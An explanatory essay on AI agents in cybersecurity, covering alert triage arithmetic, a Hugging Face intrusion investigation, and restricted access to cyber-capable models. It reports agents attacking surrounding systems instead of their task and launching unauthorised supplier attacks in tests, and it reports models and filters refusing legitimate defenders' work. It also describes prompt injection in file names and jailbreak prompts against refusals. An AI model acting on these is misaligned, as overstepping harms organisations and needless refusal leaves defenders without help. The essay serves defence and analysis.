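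It is unclear whether newer models are less likely to do this. OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether an agent would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations AISI published in September, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

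Both July incidents began in laboratories that had deliberately removed safeguards. They show what agents can do to real organisations, but not how often criminals use such agents. Criminals have no reason to publish reports of their attacks, and victims may never learn whether a person or an AI chose the commands.

### Signatures and anomalies

Defenders record network activity, such as logins, opened files and connections, and search the records for signs of an intruder. They can search for signatures, each of which identifies something known to be malicious, for example a harmful file by its hash. Signatures raise few false alarms but miss anything new, and an AI agent can write new code for every victim.

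Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour. If a billing clerk usually opens 40 records a day and the clerk's account opens 4,000 in one night, the system raises an alert. This can catch a new attack, but it also flags the clerk who works late to finish the annual accounts. It may also miss an intruder who opens only 40 records a day.

### Ten real events in a million

Suppose the hospital logs a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an attack. A detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones.

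- Malicious events flagged: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- Harmless events flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alerts are real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all events correctly. Checking every alert at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, the full working day of more than ten people. Tired staff may start closing alerts without reading them and miss attacks that the detector flagged.

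The hospital can add a second filter that examines only the flagged events. In the table, this filter is assumed to receive the ten real and 1,000 false alerts.

| Real alerts the filter keeps | False alerts the filter keeps | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.4 | 100 | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.4 | 1 | 90% |
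| 70% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1 | 87% |

For half the alerts to be real, the second filter has to reject about 99% of the false ones. This is hard because the first detector has already flagged every event the filter receives as suspicious. The share of real alerts is also not enough to judge a filter. In the last row, that share is almost as good as in the row above, but the filter discards three of the ten malicious events.

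Combining the alerts from each computer can also help. Suppose the 1,000 false alerts fall at random on 5,000 computers. Each computer then gets 0.2 on average, and only about six get three or more. An intruder who causes ten alerts on one machine would stand out. In practice, false alerts cluster, since one faulty backup program can cause hundreds, so the hospital would have more than six machines to check.

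### Triage by language models

A language model can serve as the second filter by triaging alerts. It reads each alert along with its context, such as the clerk's role, recent logins and the date of the annual accounts, and judges whether a person should look at it.

Cost is one reason to run the model second, on alerts rather than on every event. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a million events of 500 tokens each would cost $5,000 a day, while reading 1,010 alerts with 5,000 tokens of context each would cost about $50.

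An intruder could also use prompt injection, by putting an instruction to dismiss the alert in a file name or command. The hospital can limit the damage by letting the model rank alerts but not delete them, and by having people check a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones. The sample also shows how many real attacks the model misses.

There is much less evidence from live networks than from benchmarks. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK government pilot of frontier models in cyber defence, but the pilot's teams scanned code for flaws and did not triage alerts. To place its own filter in the table above, a hospital would have to test it, for example by staging harmless attacks and counting how many the filter keeps.

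### How Hugging Face investigated its intruder

Hugging Face used AI to detect and reconstruct the July intrusion. A language model sorted signals from the company's monitoring systems, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. The case shows that this method can catch a real attack, but Hugging Face did not publish its error rates, so it is unclear how often it would.

Alerts also have to reach someone who can act on them. After an intrusion that spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that its response had been too slow.

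The staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys. AI agents went through the whole log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The speed mattered because an intruder can keep using stolen credentials until someone replaces them.

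The staff first tried leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

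### Who should have access?

OpenAI and Anthropic try to solve this problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program remove some filters for approved security professionals. Wang and colleagues used both programmes to test ExploitGym. A model may still refuse approved users because it may have learned to refuse in training. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 of the tasks.

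GPT-6 Astra has several levels of access. At launch, anyone with access could use it to review code for flaws and write patches, but it refused to create exploits to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to allow such work, along with the analysis of malicious software, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would get this access first, and admits that the safeguards would initially hinder defenders more than the company wanted.

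The case for restricting access depends on what would happen if everyone got these abilities at once. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Releasing such a model without them would make it much cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Anthropic therefore gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing.

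Filters do stop ordinary attempts. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and tested GPT-5.5 with plain requests, the filters blocked it before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when given prompts designed to get around its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 such prompts would still have an 83% chance of at least one success. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has further filters and watches for repeated attempts.

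The objection to these rules is that attackers can avoid them while defenders cannot. A criminal can use an open-weight model or a stolen account, or tell the model a false story, as the group in Anthropic's 2025 report did. A hospital under attack has no time to apply for approval. Hugging Face calls this an "asymmetry problem", though it says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

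Its case is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appeared, because the attack came from OpenAI's internal tests and no outsider had bypassed the public filters. The case does show how the filters hinder defenders.

Restricting AI models seems most justified for building new exploits, where open models are still well behind. It does less good for reading logs of a past attack, since GLM-5.2, an open model, could do that in July. But the same exploit code appears in both kinds of request, so restricting one can block the other. Approving hospitals and incident responders in advance would avoid most of this problem, provided small organisations can get approval too.

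### Which side gains?

Defenders have already found many vulnerabilities with these models. AISI's engineers tested their own research platform and found that an ordinary user could reach other users' data by combining five steps. People would probably have missed this in a routine review. AISI says that finding it with one model cost less than £150 and the whole project less than £1,000. In the UK government's pilot, teams found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the public code of nine departments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. A bank in Project Glasswing also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

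Defenders also have structural advantages. They can read their own source code, test it before release and fix a flaw for every user at once. An attacker must avoid detection at every step, and evasion was the only skill in Irregular's tests that hardly improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

Attackers, however, need only one missed flaw. The ExploitGym results suggest that scanning with a single model is not enough. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview did not, even though Mythos Preview was stronger overall.

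For now, attackers probably have the advantage wherever patching is slow. Anthropic expects a dangerous period in which AI finds flaws faster than people fix them, followed by one in which developers catch most flaws before release and hacking becomes much rarer. The backlog of unpatched flaws is consistent with the first part. The second is plausible for software that companies still maintain, but no measurement yet supports it. Benchmarks and counts of repaired flaws do not show whether break-ins are becoming more or less common.

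The benefits would also reach organisations at different times. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business may never get a patch. The hospital can put the scanner on a separate part of the network, allow it to contact only the server that stores its images, and raise an alert if it tries to connect to anything else. These measures work whether or not attackers use AI, and do not depend on anyone finding the flaw first.
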